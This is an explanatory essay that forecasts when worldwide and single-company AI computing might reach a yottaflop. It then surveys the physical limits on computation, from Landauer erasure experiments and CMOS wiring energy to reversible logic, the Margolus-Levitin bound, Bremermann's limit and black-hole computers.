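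Epoch AI expects worldwide AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Growing new capacity 2.5-fold a year would require far more spending. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending would have to grow about 1.9-fold a year and would reach roughly $7 trillion in 2029. In 2025, however, new capacity grew 2.7-fold while the big cloud companies spent 70% more, so a dollar seems to have bought about 1.6 times as much capacity as in 2024. If that rate of improvement continued, $4 trillion would be enough in 2029. Reaching a yottaflop in mid-2029 would thus require the world to spend about 4% to 7% of its present output on AI hardware and buildings, which has no precedent in the history of computing.

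A dollar buys more computing partly because the large buyers now design their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2024 one of Google's TPUs cost the company about $4,400 per H100-equivalent, while an H100 cost about $25,000. A company gets this saving only once, when it switches to its own chips.

Forecasters disagree even about current spending. The market research firm IDC, quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, counts $318 billion of AI infrastructure investment in 2025 and expects annual investment to pass $1 trillion by 2029, which implies growth of about a third a year. Applying that growth rate to Epoch AI's estimate of the computing stock, with chips becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, gives a yottaflop in early 2031.

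If spending instead stopped growing after 2026, the capacity added each year would still grow by a factor of 1.3 annually because chips improve. With chips retired after four to six years, the total in use would reach a yottaflop in 2032 or 2033, a delay of only three or four years. Only a collapse in spending or an end to improvements in chips would delay it much further.

There are good reasons to expect growth to continue for now. Epoch AI's Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla found in May 2026 that demand for tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, which suggests that buyers want more chips than factories can supply. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, more than tripled its annualized revenue in one quarter,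 from $9 billion to $30 billion. In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the first thing to stop the leading companies.

Supply has also grown very quickly in some quarters. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. In the first quarter of 2024, all the manufacturers in Epoch AI's data together sold fewer than 1 million.

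Google hopes to increase its computing capacity faster than any rate in the table. Evans (2025), a technology analyst, reports that Google's head of AI infrastructure said the company should think of doubling capacity every six months, and of a hundredfold increase in five years, without more money or power. The two targets don't match, because doubling every six months would give a thousandfold increase in that time. A hundredfold increase means doubling every nine months, as AMD's forecast does. If Google managed even that within those limits, most objections about money and electricity would lose their force, but speed per dollar has improved far more slowly.

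### One company, one site, one scientific machine

For forecasting machine intelligence, the computing speed one company could use at once may matter more than the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and had quadrupled its capacity in each of the two previous years. At that rate, it would reach a yottaflop in early 2030. It would then hold more than half of the world's AI chips, even if the total stock kept doubling every nine months.

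Epoch AI's Josh You considered a similar case, in which the two leading companies have 20% of the world's computing capacity and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply. To keep quadrupling, they would need worldwide spending to more than double every year, which he thinks is feasible only if AI speeds up economic growth dramatically. A single company would therefore probably reach a yottaflop some years after the world does.

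Amazon's New Carlisle data centre in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, passed a zettaflop in March 2026. A zettaflop takes about 505,000 H100-equivalents at 8 bits. A yottaflop is 454 times the capacity of Colossus 2. If the record for a single site keeps doubling every seven months, as it has recently, some site would reach a yottaflop in August 2031. Building plans to 2028 imply a doubling time of about ten months, which would put the date in late 2033.

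Neither date looks likely for one place. Even with five more years of efficiency gains, the computers would draw about 100 GW, nine times New York City's peak demand, and the largest site today draws about one. Companies would more probably spread the chips over dozens of sites. (Epoch AI's definition of a data centre already covers groups of buildings up to about ten kilometres apart, which may not share a network, so its largest "site" is not always one machine.)

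A yottaflop of 64-bit arithmetic on one supercomputer is much further away. LineShine's speed of 2.2 × 10^18 operations per second would have to double 18.8 times. The TOP500 leader's speed has doubled every 16 months since 1993, and at that rate it would reach a yottaflop around the end of 2051. But the combined speed of all 500 machines on the list has recently doubled only every two years, which would bring the whole list to a yottaflop in 2058. Since the leader can't be faster than the whole list, the 2051 date assumes that growth returns to its earlier rate. If each doubling takes four years, as the latest one did, the date moves past 2100. Even a 64-bit zettaflop would not arrive until 2038 at the long-run rate, or until the 2060s at four years per doubling.

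AI spending does little to shorten that wait. If the world built its 8-bit yottaflop only from Rubin chips, those chips would together do about 1.9 zettaflops at 64 bits, roughly 1/500 of a yottaflop.

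## How far can energy, heat and wiring let ordinary chips go?

An H100 draws up to 700 watts and does 1.979 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so each operation uses about 3.5 × 10^-13 joules. At that rate, a yottaflop takes about 350 gigawatts for the chips alone. The 430-gigawatt figure derived from Colossus 2 also covers the rest of the computers. Every forecast of a yottaflop depends on the energy per operation continuing to fall. Physics allows it to fall enormously, but ordinary transistors and wires will stop improving long before they reach the physical limit.

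### The heat of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must give off heat when it loses information. The derivation is short.

1. Entropy measures how many states a system could be in. For W equally likely states it is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin.
2. A memory cell that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2.
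3. Resetting the cell to 0, whatever it held before, leaves one possible state and an entropy of zero.
4. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
5. Heat Q released at temperature T raises the entropy of the surroundings by Q/T. So Q is at least kT ln 2.

At room temperature this Landauer limit is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) explains that it applies to any operation whose inputs cannot be worked out from its output. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three pairs of inputs. If the inputs are random, two bits go in and about 0.81 come out, so a gate that discards its inputs must give off at least 1.19 times the limit as heat.

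Bérut and colleagues tested the principle with a glass bead two micrometres across, floating in water. A laser jumping rapidly between two spots created two traps for the bead, the left representing 0 and the right 1. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser to lower the barrier between the traps, moved the water to drag the bead left, and raised the barrier again. They calculated the heat from the bead's path and repeated each version of the procedure a few hundred times. Slower erasures gave off less heat, and the trend extrapolated to 0.72 kT for an infinitely slow one. The theoretical minimum is kT ln 2, or about 0.693 kT.

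The bead sometimes escaped before the barrier was back up, so the erasure never worked more than about 95% of the time, and the average left out the failures. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, used a higher barrier, which made erasure complete, and measured work of 0.71 ± 0.03 kT. In a control, they lowered and raised the barrier without pushing the particle to either side. The particle then had two possible states at the end, as at the beginning, and the work was only 0.05 kT. This is strong evidence that the work in the erasure experiment comes from losing information rather than from handling the particle.

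Some physicists and philosophers had doubted the principle, and later groups tested it in other systems. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) reviews several of these tests, including one on a single atom and one that moved charge through a resistor without erasing anything and gave off much less heat than kT ln 2. All such experiments count only the energy exchanged with the memory. In a typical cycle, the laser that lit Jun and colleagues' particle emitted more than 10^19 times as much.

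If each operation of a yottaflop machine erased one bit at the Landauer limit, the machine would need 2.9 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle. But an 8-bit multiplication passes through many gates, so one erasure per operation is too few. With a generous allowance of a thousand erasures per operation, the machine would need 2.9 megawatts. An H100 uses about 120,000 times more energy per operation than this machine would.

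### Why real chips use so much more

The first reason is reliability. Heat jostles electrons as it jostles a bead in water, so a low barrier doesn't hold a bit for long. Bérut and colleagues' bead stayed in its trap for about 3,000 seconds behind a barrier of 8 kT, but only about ten seconds behind one of 2.2 kT. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks 1.8 billion times a second. If heat flips each transistor with a probability of about e^(-E/kT) per tick, keeping the whole chip to one error a year takes an energy E of about 64 kT, or 90 times the Landauer limit.

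Wires use far more energy. Charging and discharging a wire takes an energy of C × V², where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) and V is the voltage. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that the H100 has about 240 nanometres of wire for each transistor that switches. (CMOS is the standard way of building chips from silicon transistors.) Charging and discharging that much wire at 0.7 volts takes about 8,000 times the Landauer limit. Shrinking a chip shortens its wires, but their capacitance per centimetre stayed at about 2 picofarads from 2007 to 2022.

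Longer journeys cost more still. Ho and colleagues collected typical figures, in femtojoules (10^-15 joules). On this scale the Landauer limit is 0.0000029.

| Task | Energy in femtojoules |
|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 0.1–100 |
| One 16-bit floating-point operation | 150 |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 |
| Reading one bit from main memory | 5,000 |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1,000–10,000 |

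On these figures, fetching a single 8-bit number from memory takes 40,000 femtojoules, over a hundred times the energy the H100 uses for an 8-bit operation. The chip is efficient only if it uses each number it fetches many times. Running the H100's memory at its full 3.35 terabytes per second would take about 130 of the chip's 700 watts.

Forecasters once expected leakage to become the largest use of power in chips. At the leakage rate of older transistors, 80 billion of them would waste about 520 watts. Chipmakers avoided this in the 2010s by switching to a transistor shape called the FinFET, in which the gate that controls the current wraps around a thin fin of silicon. Ho and colleagues calculate that the same number of FinFETs would leak about a hundredth of a watt.

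### The best an ordinary chip could do

Ho and colleagues estimated the highest efficiency conventional chips can reach. They added the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging wires and gave each quantity a range of best achievable values.

| Quantity | Best achievable | Recent chips |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch, in joules | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 | 10^-16 or more |
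| Transistor switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 (4-bit) | up to 15,000 (16-bit) |
| Wire capacitance, in picofarads per centimetre | 0.2 to 2 | 2 |
| Wire per switch, in nanometres | 12.5 to 190 | 240 |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.7 |

The lower end for switches comes from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It needs about 300 transistors, and typically about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch at each tick. Voltage matters most for the wires because their energy depends on the square of the voltage. In theory a transistor can work at 36 millivolts, but its "on" current would then be only four times its "off" current, and correcting the resulting errors would use up the energy saved.

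Drawing values at random from these ranges many times gave a best guess for the efficiency limit of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. To compare this with the H100, Ho and colleagues assumed that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. This makes the limit about 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation is a factor of five either way, giving a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times.

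Newer chips have used up little of this room. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips would do 1.4 × 10^13 4-bit operations per joule without sparsity, counting all of the site's power. The best guess is still about 340 times higher. This is more than the earlier factor of 207 because real chips gain less from short numbers than the square rule predicts. Rubin is only about nine times as fast at 4 bits as at 16.

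If speed per watt keeps improving 1.34-fold a year, it will reach 207 times that of the 2022 H100 in about 2040. One standard deviation either way puts the date at 2035 or 2046. A yottaflop of 8-bit arithmetic would then need only one or two gigawatts, which a site not much larger than Colossus 2 could supply. By the 2040s, electricity would probably no longer prevent a single site from running a yottaflop.

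The estimate may be too optimistic, since it counts only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit and leaves out moving data to and from memory. On the other hand, it covers only today's kind of chip. Ho and colleagues excluded optical links, carbon nanotubes, memory that does arithmetic, and circuits that recover their energy.

Engineers have often got around a limit by breaking one of its assumptions. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) collects examples. Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask, and diffraction blurs details much smaller than the wavelength. With a laser wavelength of 193 nanometres and the best lenses, the smallest printable feature should have been about 69 nanometres. Manufacturers used the same laser for chip generations from 45 down to 14 nanometres, because they learned to distort the mask so that the blurred image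 came out right. Another example is the FinFET, which kept transistors workable after their insulating layer had thinned to a few atoms.

Forecasters have also been too optimistic. The industry expected 45-nanometre processors to run at 10 gigahertz, but they ran at 3 to 4. Markov puts the minimum supply voltage at about 0.2 volts, within Ho and colleagues' range. Circuits running near this minimum can use up to a hundred times less energy, but they are much slower.

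### Signals take time to arrive

Light travels 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of an H100, and signals in a chip's thin wires are much slower. Markov notes that one clock cycle is already too short for a signal to cross a whole chip. Packing wires more closely requires thinner wires, which are slower because they have more resistance. Designers boost weak signals with repeaters, which made up 50% to 80% of the gates in the high-performance chips of 2014.

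Distance also limits how much a machine of any size can gain from working in parallel. Markov recounts a 1988 argument by Fisher. If a parallel machine must finish in t ticks, only processors within a distance proportional to t can affect the answer, because signals travel at a finite speed. A flat machine has about t² processors within that distance, and each does at most t steps, so the machine can do about t³ useful steps. A solid machine can do about t⁴. Leaving aside constant factors, a problem of 10^24 steps therefore takes at least 100 million ticks on a flat machine and a million on a solid one.

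For AI, the most important case is training a single large model. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how large a three-month training run could be if money and chips were unlimited. A neural network consists of layers, each of which needs the output of the one before. Training passes a batch of text forward through the layers, passes corrections back and adjusts the weights before starting the next batch, so both the layers and the batches must be processed in order.

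- With 100 blocks of two layers each, one pass forward and back takes 400 multiplications in a row.
- Each takes at least about 9 microseconds, for the chip to start the work and for chips to exchange results. One training step therefore lasts at least 3.6 milliseconds.
- Three months has room for about 2.2 billion such steps.
- At 4 million tokens per batch, the model sees 8.8 × 10^15 tokens.
- By a common rule, the best number of weights is one for every 20 tokens, or 4.4 × 10^14.
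- Each weight needs about six operations per token, for a total of about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

More chips can't raise this total, because they don't shorten the 9 microseconds. A yottaflop machine running at full speed for three months would do 8 × 10^30 operations, about a third of the total. On these assumptions, a company with more than about three yottaflops could not use the excess in a single three-month training run, but it could train several models at once or run more copies of a finished one.

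Efficiency falls much earlier. When a company spreads the same model over more chips, each chip does less arithmetic but must still exchange a lot of data with the others. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that H100s begin to spend much of their time waiting for data in training runs of about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Over three months, that averages 2.5 zettaflops, which is not far below the peak speed of all the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Their baseline assumes fast connections within groups of eight chips. Larger groups, such as the 72 chips in NVIDIA's newer racks, should raise the threshold.

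The result depends heavily on batch size. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how to adjust the weights, but past a certain size more text adds little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that this useful size grows slowly as models improve, but data from the Chinese company DeepSeek suggest it grows faster. If those data are right, training could stay efficient up to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, and the absolute limit would rise to 3 × 10^36 FLOP, at which point a run would use more energy than the world uses in a year. Better hardware would help less. Cutting every delay tenfold and joining all the chips with the fastest links would extend efficient training to about 5 × 10^31 FLOP.

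Cost may limit computing before energy, heat or wiring does. At rental prices in September 2024, a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars.

### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only when a computer loses information. As Jun and colleagues recount, the physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that logical operations need not lose any. One example is the Toffoli gate, which takes in three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. The gate leaves the first two bits unchanged, so applying it again restores the original three.

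A long computation made of such gates leaves behind a large number of intermediate results. Erasing them would give off the heat that the gates had saved, so Bennett's method runs the computation backwards:

1. Compute the answer with reversible gates, and keep every intermediate result.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory. Nothing is lost, since the memory was known to hold zeros.
3. Undo the computation gate by gate, from the last to the first. Each intermediate result turns back into the zero it started from.

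The machine then holds the input, the answer and clean working memory, and it has erased nothing. The method doubles the number of steps and needs memory for every intermediate result. The machine can use less memory if it runs for longer. It runs the first half of the computation, saves the state it has reached, runs the second half, and then reverses the first half to clear the saved state. It splits each half in the same way, down to single stages. For a computation of 1,024 stages, this cuts the number of saved states from 1,024 to about eleven, but the machine has to run 59,049 stages instead of 2,048.

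In today's circuits, reversible logic could save energy long before the Landauer limit matters. An ordinary gate charges a wire suddenly and later dumps the charge, turning all the energy into heat. If a circuit moves the charge CV gradually over a time t, the current is CV/t, and the heat in a resistance R is (CV/t)² × R × t, or C²V²R/t. Taking twice as long halves the loss, and the power supply can recover the rest. This method, called adiabatic logic, requires reversibility because, as *RENESIS* (2026) explains, the charge has no path back to the supply unless the circuit undoes the computation that put it there. An adiabatic circuit that loses a bit therefore wastes the full switching energy, which is thousands of times the Landauer limit.

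The idea has been slow to reach products. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, recommended reversible logic for saving energy in 1984, and about a dozen research programmes have since made adiabatic test chips, according to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026). The most advanced commercial attempt is Ice River, a test chip from the London company Vaire. Its on-chip power supply swings energy back and forth like a pendulum instead of discarding it, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

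Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for a simple bank of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, both at 500 megahertz. The adder's factor means an energy saving of about 29%, close to the 30% reported in TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'*. Ordinary AI computers improve that much in about fourteen months. Vaire also claimed that it could halve the electricity for many computations, but nobody outside the company had verified the results when Kahn (2025) reported this. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the first chip's logic was deliberately simple and that the second would aim for competitive speed and size. The company hopes to have production chips this decade, and says on its *Whitepapers* page that it believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years.

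Superconducting circuits, which carry current without resistance at very low temperatures, come much closer to the limit. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites an 8-bit adder from 2019 that gave off 24 kT per junction. In a circuit at 4 kelvin, this is less than the Landauer limit at room temperature. But a refrigerator has to pump the heat out, and even a perfect one would raise the total to 24 kT at room temperature, about 35 times the limit. In 2014, Markov doubted that such circuits could be scaled up to a useful size.

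His main objection to reversible logic in ordinary chips is that 30% to 60% of their energy goes into wires and repeaters, which lose no information anyway. This objection applies to changing the logic alone, but it is weaker against adiabatic chips, which can recover charge from wires as well as from gates. He adds that a computation can't use zero energy at a finite speed, because quantum mechanics requires more energy for faster steps (the Margolus-Levitin bound states this precisely).

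Cost is the more immediate problem. According to *RENESIS*, speed trades for energy roughly one for one, so halving the energy per operation takes twice as many chips for the same work, plus extra circuits for undoing computations. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and five years of electricity for it at about $3,000. Doing the same work on two chips at half speed would save about $1,500 of electricity but add $30,000 for the second chip. This would be worthwhile only if electricity cost more than twice as much as the hardware, or if a company could buy more chips but not more power.

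## How fast could any computer be, up to the Planck scale?

Even a reversible computer, which could reuse the same energy at every step, would need more energy to run faster. Under quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to reach a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. It can therefore take at most 2E/πħ steps per second, or about 6 × 10^33 per joule. Margolus and Levitin proved this limit, called the Margolus-Levitin bound, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* in 1998.

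By this bound alone, 10^24 steps per second need 1.7 × 10^-10 joules, slightly more than the rest energy of one hydrogen atom. If each floating-point operation takes a thousand logical steps, a yottaflop needs 1.7 × 10^-7 joules, about the kinetic energy of a flying mosquito. The bound concerns only the energy in use at any moment, whereas the 350 gigawatts that a yottaflop of H100s would draw is lost as heat.

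### Why faster steps need more energy

Two quantum states are distinct (physicists say orthogonal) if a measurement can tell them apart with certainty. Any state is a combination of energy levels, each with a complex weight that can be pictured as a clock hand. In an isolated system, each hand keeps its length and turns at a speed proportional to its level's energy. Nothing else changes, so the system reaches a state distinct from its starting one only when the angles between the hands have changed enough.

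Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* gives the example of a NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The gate acts on a qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit.

1. The qubit has two energy levels, at 0 and 2E. An equal combination of them has an average energy of E.
2. The state 0 is the sum of the two levels, and the state 1 is their difference.
3. The lower level's hand stands still. The upper level's hand turns at 2E/ħ radians per second.
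4. After half a turn, or π radians, the upper level's weight has changed sign. The sum has become the difference, so 0 has become 1.
5. Half a turn at that speed takes πħ/2E.

This gate runs exactly at the bound. To show that no system can do better, Margolus and Levitin looked at the overlap between the starting state and the state at time t, which begins at 1 and reaches 0 when the states are distinct. The overlap is the sum of p × e^(-iεt/ħ) over all levels, where ε is a level's energy and p its share of the state. For any x of zero or more, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Setting x = εt/ħ and averaging over the levels gives

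average cosine ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ − (2/π) × average sine.

When the overlap is zero, both averages are zero, so 2Et/πħ must be at least 1.

Mandelstam and Tamm had already derived a similar bound in 1945, using the spread of the energy instead of its average. It left a loophole, because a state with a low average energy can still have an enormous spread if it includes a tiny share of a very high energy level. *Quantum speed limits* (2017) recounts that many then assumed, without much justification, that the longer of the two minimum times was the true limit. In *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, Levitin and Toffoli (2009) proved that only a two-level state like the one in the NOT gate reaches this limit exactly. Other states can come arbitrarily close to it.

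The NOT gate alternates between two states. A system that cycles through N distinct states needs at least (N−1)/N × πħ/E to move from each state to the next. For N = 2 this equals the NOT gate's time, and for a very long cycle it is nearly twice that. Margolus and Levitin therefore put the limit for long computations at about 3 × 10^33 operations per second per joule. Lloyd's totals use the faster two-state rate, so they may be too high by a factor of two.

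### A computer weighing one kilogram

A kilogram of matter has a rest energy, mc², of 9.0 × 10^16 joules. In 2000 Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer using all of this energy to compute could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

The number of gates that share the energy doesn't change this total. One gate with all the energy does 2E/πħ operations per second. If N gates have E/N each, every gate does 2E/πħN, for the same total. Adding processors speeds up a real computer because each one brings its own energy and mass. Lloyd's machine has a fixed amount of energy, so ten gates would each run at a tenth of the speed of a single gate.

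Lloyd gives two reasons why ordinary computers are so much slower. Nearly all their energy is locked up in the mass of their atoms, and they use billions of electrons to hold one bit. But even the energy chips use would allow far more speed. Switching a transistor in a recent chip takes about 10^-16 joules, which by the energy bound is enough to flip a bit in 1.7 × 10^-18 seconds. An H100's clock tick is over 300 million times longer, so a shortage of energy in each switch did not stall clock rates.

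Memory has a separate limit, set by entropy. A system with W possible states can store log₂ W bits, so its entropy limits how much information it can hold, as *Limitations on Quantum Information from Black Hole Physics* explains. To estimate the most that a kilogram of matter could store in a litre, Lloyd supposed that all the matter had turned into radiation, which has far more possible states. The radiation, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion, would have a temperature of 5.9 × 10^8 kelvin and could hold about 2 × 10^31 bits. Having ten thousand times as many kinds of particle would raise this estimate only tenfold.

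With all its memory in use, this computer could flip each bit about 2.5 × 10^19 times a second. A bit could flip nearly 10^10 times in the roughly 3 × 10^-10 seconds light needs to cross the litre. Distant parts would therefore have to work almost independently, so the machine would suit only highly parallel problems.

The calculation also assumes perfect control. A real machine makes errors, and correcting them means erasing bits, which produces heat (the Landauer limit). Lloyd calculated how fast a litre of such radiation could send erased bits out through its surface. The computer would overheat if it made more than about one error in 10^10 operations. Even at that error rate, it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, about the power output of the Sun, and would use the energy equivalent of its own mass in less than a nanosecond. He concluded that the machine would have to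 run well below its maximum speed.

A solid computer is less far-fetched. A kilogram of ordinary matter contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. Lloyd estimates that if each nucleus stored one bit, and electrical forces between nuclei and electrons did the logic, the computer could perform about 10^15 operations per bit per second, or 10^40 operations per second in total. Getting data in and out would still be difficult. At 10^12 bits per second, reading even 10^23 bits one after another would take over three thousand years.

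### Bremermann's earlier limit

The Berkeley mathematician Hans Bremermann had reached a similar figure nearly four decades earlier. In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962), he conjectured that no computer or living thing can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram. He reasoned that a machine must represent information physically, for example by whether an energy level is occupied. He took Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to mean that measuring an energy to within ΔE takes at least a time h/ΔE, where h is 2πħ. A machine makes the best use of its energy by dividing it into units of ΔE, each standing for one bit. A machine of mass m can then process at most mc²/h bits per second.

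For one kilogram this is 1.36 × 10^50, exactly a quarter of Lloyd's figure. Bremermann's own figure is slightly higher because he rounded up.

Bremermann's derivation met heavy criticism. According to Lloyd, the uncertainty principle limits how quickly a state with a given energy spread can change, not how quickly one can measure energy. Critics also objected that Bremermann ignored cases where several distinct states have the same energy, as well as nonlinear methods of communication. Those methods matter because he counted bits sent through channels inside the machine. Landauer (1996), in *Minimal Energy Requirements in Communication*, proposed ways of sending information with no unavoidable minimum energy per bit. The Margolus-Levitin bound avoids these difficulties by counting changes of state.

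Bremermann wanted to show that speed alone can't solve problems whose possibilities multiply exponentially. By his limit, a computer as heavy as the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could process about 10^93 bits, far fewer than the 10^120 or so possible sequences of moves in chess. Cryptographers can also use the limit to choose key lengths, as the encyclopedia article *Bremermann's limit* explains. At one guess per operation, a computer as heavy as the Earth could try every 256-bit key in about two and a half minutes, but trying every 512-bit key would take 5 × 10^71 years.

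W. W. Bledsoe, to whom Bremermann had sent the conjecture, used it to find a limit for serial machines. Even a memory of two bits needs some matter to hold them, and a signal has to cross that matter. If the matter is no denser than 20 grams per cubic centimetre, slightly above the density of gold, reading the memory takes at least 10^-20 seconds. A serial machine could therefore do at most about 10^20 steps per second, over 50 billion times an H100's clock rate. This result doesn't depend much on whether Bremermann's derivation was right, because it varies with the fourth root of his limit. Using Lloyd's figure instead shortens the minimum time by a factor of only 1.4.

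### Computing with a black hole

A denser computer can run more serially because its signals travel less far, but it has less memory. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found that a sphere of radius R and energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light. For a kilogram in a litre, this Bekenstein bound is about 10^42 bits, far above the 2 × 10^31 that Lloyd's radiation could store.

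A kilogram of matter squeezed to its smallest possible size, a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres, becomes a black hole much smaller than a proton. Its memory is then exactly Bekenstein's maximum, 3.8 × 10^16 bits, or about 4.8 petabytes. Colossus's 200,000 chips hold over three times as much, assuming each has the 80 gigabytes of an H100.

The black hole has the same energy as the litre-sized computer, so its limit is also 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. But it has far fewer bits, so each could flip more often, about 1.4 × 10^34 times a second. Lloyd calls this kind of computation fully serial because flipping a bit takes about as long as sending a signal around the hole, so every bit can influence every other within roughly one operation.

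To use a black hole as a computer, someone would have to encode the input in the matter that forms the hole and read the answer from the radiation it gives off as it evaporates. A one-kilogram hole would last about 10^-19 seconds and could do at most about 10^32 operations in that time. This works only if black holes return the information that went into them, in altered form. Lloyd cites work in string theory that suggests they do, but he leaves open whether anyone could build such a computer even in principle. Answering that question would require a theory that unites gravity and quantum mechanics.

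### The Planck scale

That theory is also needed at the Planck scale, which physicists define by combining c, ħ and the gravitational constant. The Planck length is 1.6 × 10^-35 metres and the Planck mass is 2.2 × 10^-8 kilograms. The energy bound limits a computer of one Planck mass to 1.2 × 10^43 operations per second, not far below the 1.9 × 10^43 it would do at one operation per Planck time.

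A kilogram is 46 million Planck masses, so its limit is about 29 million operations per Planck time. Many bits change at once, so no single operation has to take less than a Planck time. Each bit flips about once every 7 × 10^23 Planck times in Lloyd's litre of radiation, and about once every 1.3 billion Planck times in the one-kilogram black hole.

Gravity limits how fast a single gate can flip. The energy bound alone would let one gate use the whole kilogram's energy and flip every 1.8 × 10^-51 seconds, but the gate can't be smaller than a black hole of the same mass, and light needs 5 × 10^-36 seconds to travel even that hole's radius. A heavier gate has more energy, which shortens its minimum flip time, but it also has a larger minimum radius, which light takes longer to travel. The two times are equal at about 0.9 Planck masses, where both are 1.8 Planck times. A single chain of steps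 therefore couldn't run much faster than about 10^43 steps per second. This estimate is rough because it applies present theories where they stop being reliable.

The limit is much higher for a machine of fixed size and any mass. Hsu's *Physical limits on information processing* combines the energy bound with the requirement that the machine not collapse into a black hole. The most energy a device can contain without collapsing is proportional to its width. Ignoring factors near one, it can therefore do at most one operation per Planck time for each Planck length of its width. A one-litre device is about 6 × 10^33 Planck lengths across, which gives roughly 10^77 operations per second. To reach that speed, it would need almost the mass of a litre-sized black hole, which is about seven times the mass of the Earth.

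Under this limit, a machine with a thousand times the volume is only ten times as fast, because a large object has to be less dense than a small one to avoid collapsing into a black hole. Hsu found that black holes appear to run at his limit.

### Does every step need a distinct state?

The energy bound limits how often a system can reach a fully distinct state. It limits computation only if every useful step requires one. The link between energy and speed nevertheless looks so close that Michael Frank, in *On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation*, suggested treating the two as the same quantity.

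Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that this isn't always so. The stages of a computation with G gates can be pictured as points along a line, where stage x is the state after the first x gates. An ordinary computer occupies one stage at a time. In Jordan's design, the system is a wave that covers many stages at once and moves steadily along the line. After moving one stage, the wave still overlaps almost completely with its earlier position, so the overall state has hardly changed.

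A wave this broad would normally begin with some gates already done and end with some unfinished. Jordan avoids this by adding idle stages at both ends. His worked example has 2G idle stages before the real gates and 2G after, and a final measurement finds the finished answer with at least 88% probability. The computer passes through about the same number of distinct states however large G is, so the ratio of speed to energy grows in proportion to G, without limit.

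This does not give an arbitrarily fast computer. If the forces between qubits have a fixed strength, the speed stays constant or falls as G grows, and the ratio of speed to energy rises only because the energy falls faster. Higher speed at constant energy would require ever stronger forces. Nobody knows whether some other design could avoid this, or whether Jordan's could withstand noise. He thinks unlimited speed is unlikely and that a limit would reappear if one also assumed a maximum density of qubits and a maximum signal speed.

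These assumptions give almost the same number. In Lloyd's litre of radiation, 2 × 10^31 bits would be about 4 × 10^-12 metres apart on average, and light covers that distance in 1.2 × 10^-20 seconds. If each bit took part in one operation in that time, the total would be around 10^51 per second, close to Lloyd's 5.4 × 10^50. So although Jordan's objection to the argument from energy is correct, it probably changes the practical limit very little.

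### Quantum computers have the same limit

Lloyd's and Hsu's limits apply to quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. Margolus and Levitin point out that a quantum computer also generally passes through a series of nearly distinct states. For at least some inputs, its final state must differ clearly from its initial one, or it would have computed nothing useful.

Some quantum computers already run at the energy bound, if one counts only the energy of the interactions that carry out their operations. In the early machines that Lloyd describes, each bit was the spin of an atomic nucleus in a magnetic field, and it flipped as fast as the energy of its interaction with the field allowed. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) says that quantum gates in general reach the bound when energy is counted this way. Living things process information much more slowly than the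 bound allows, except in processes such as the absorption of light in photosynthesis.

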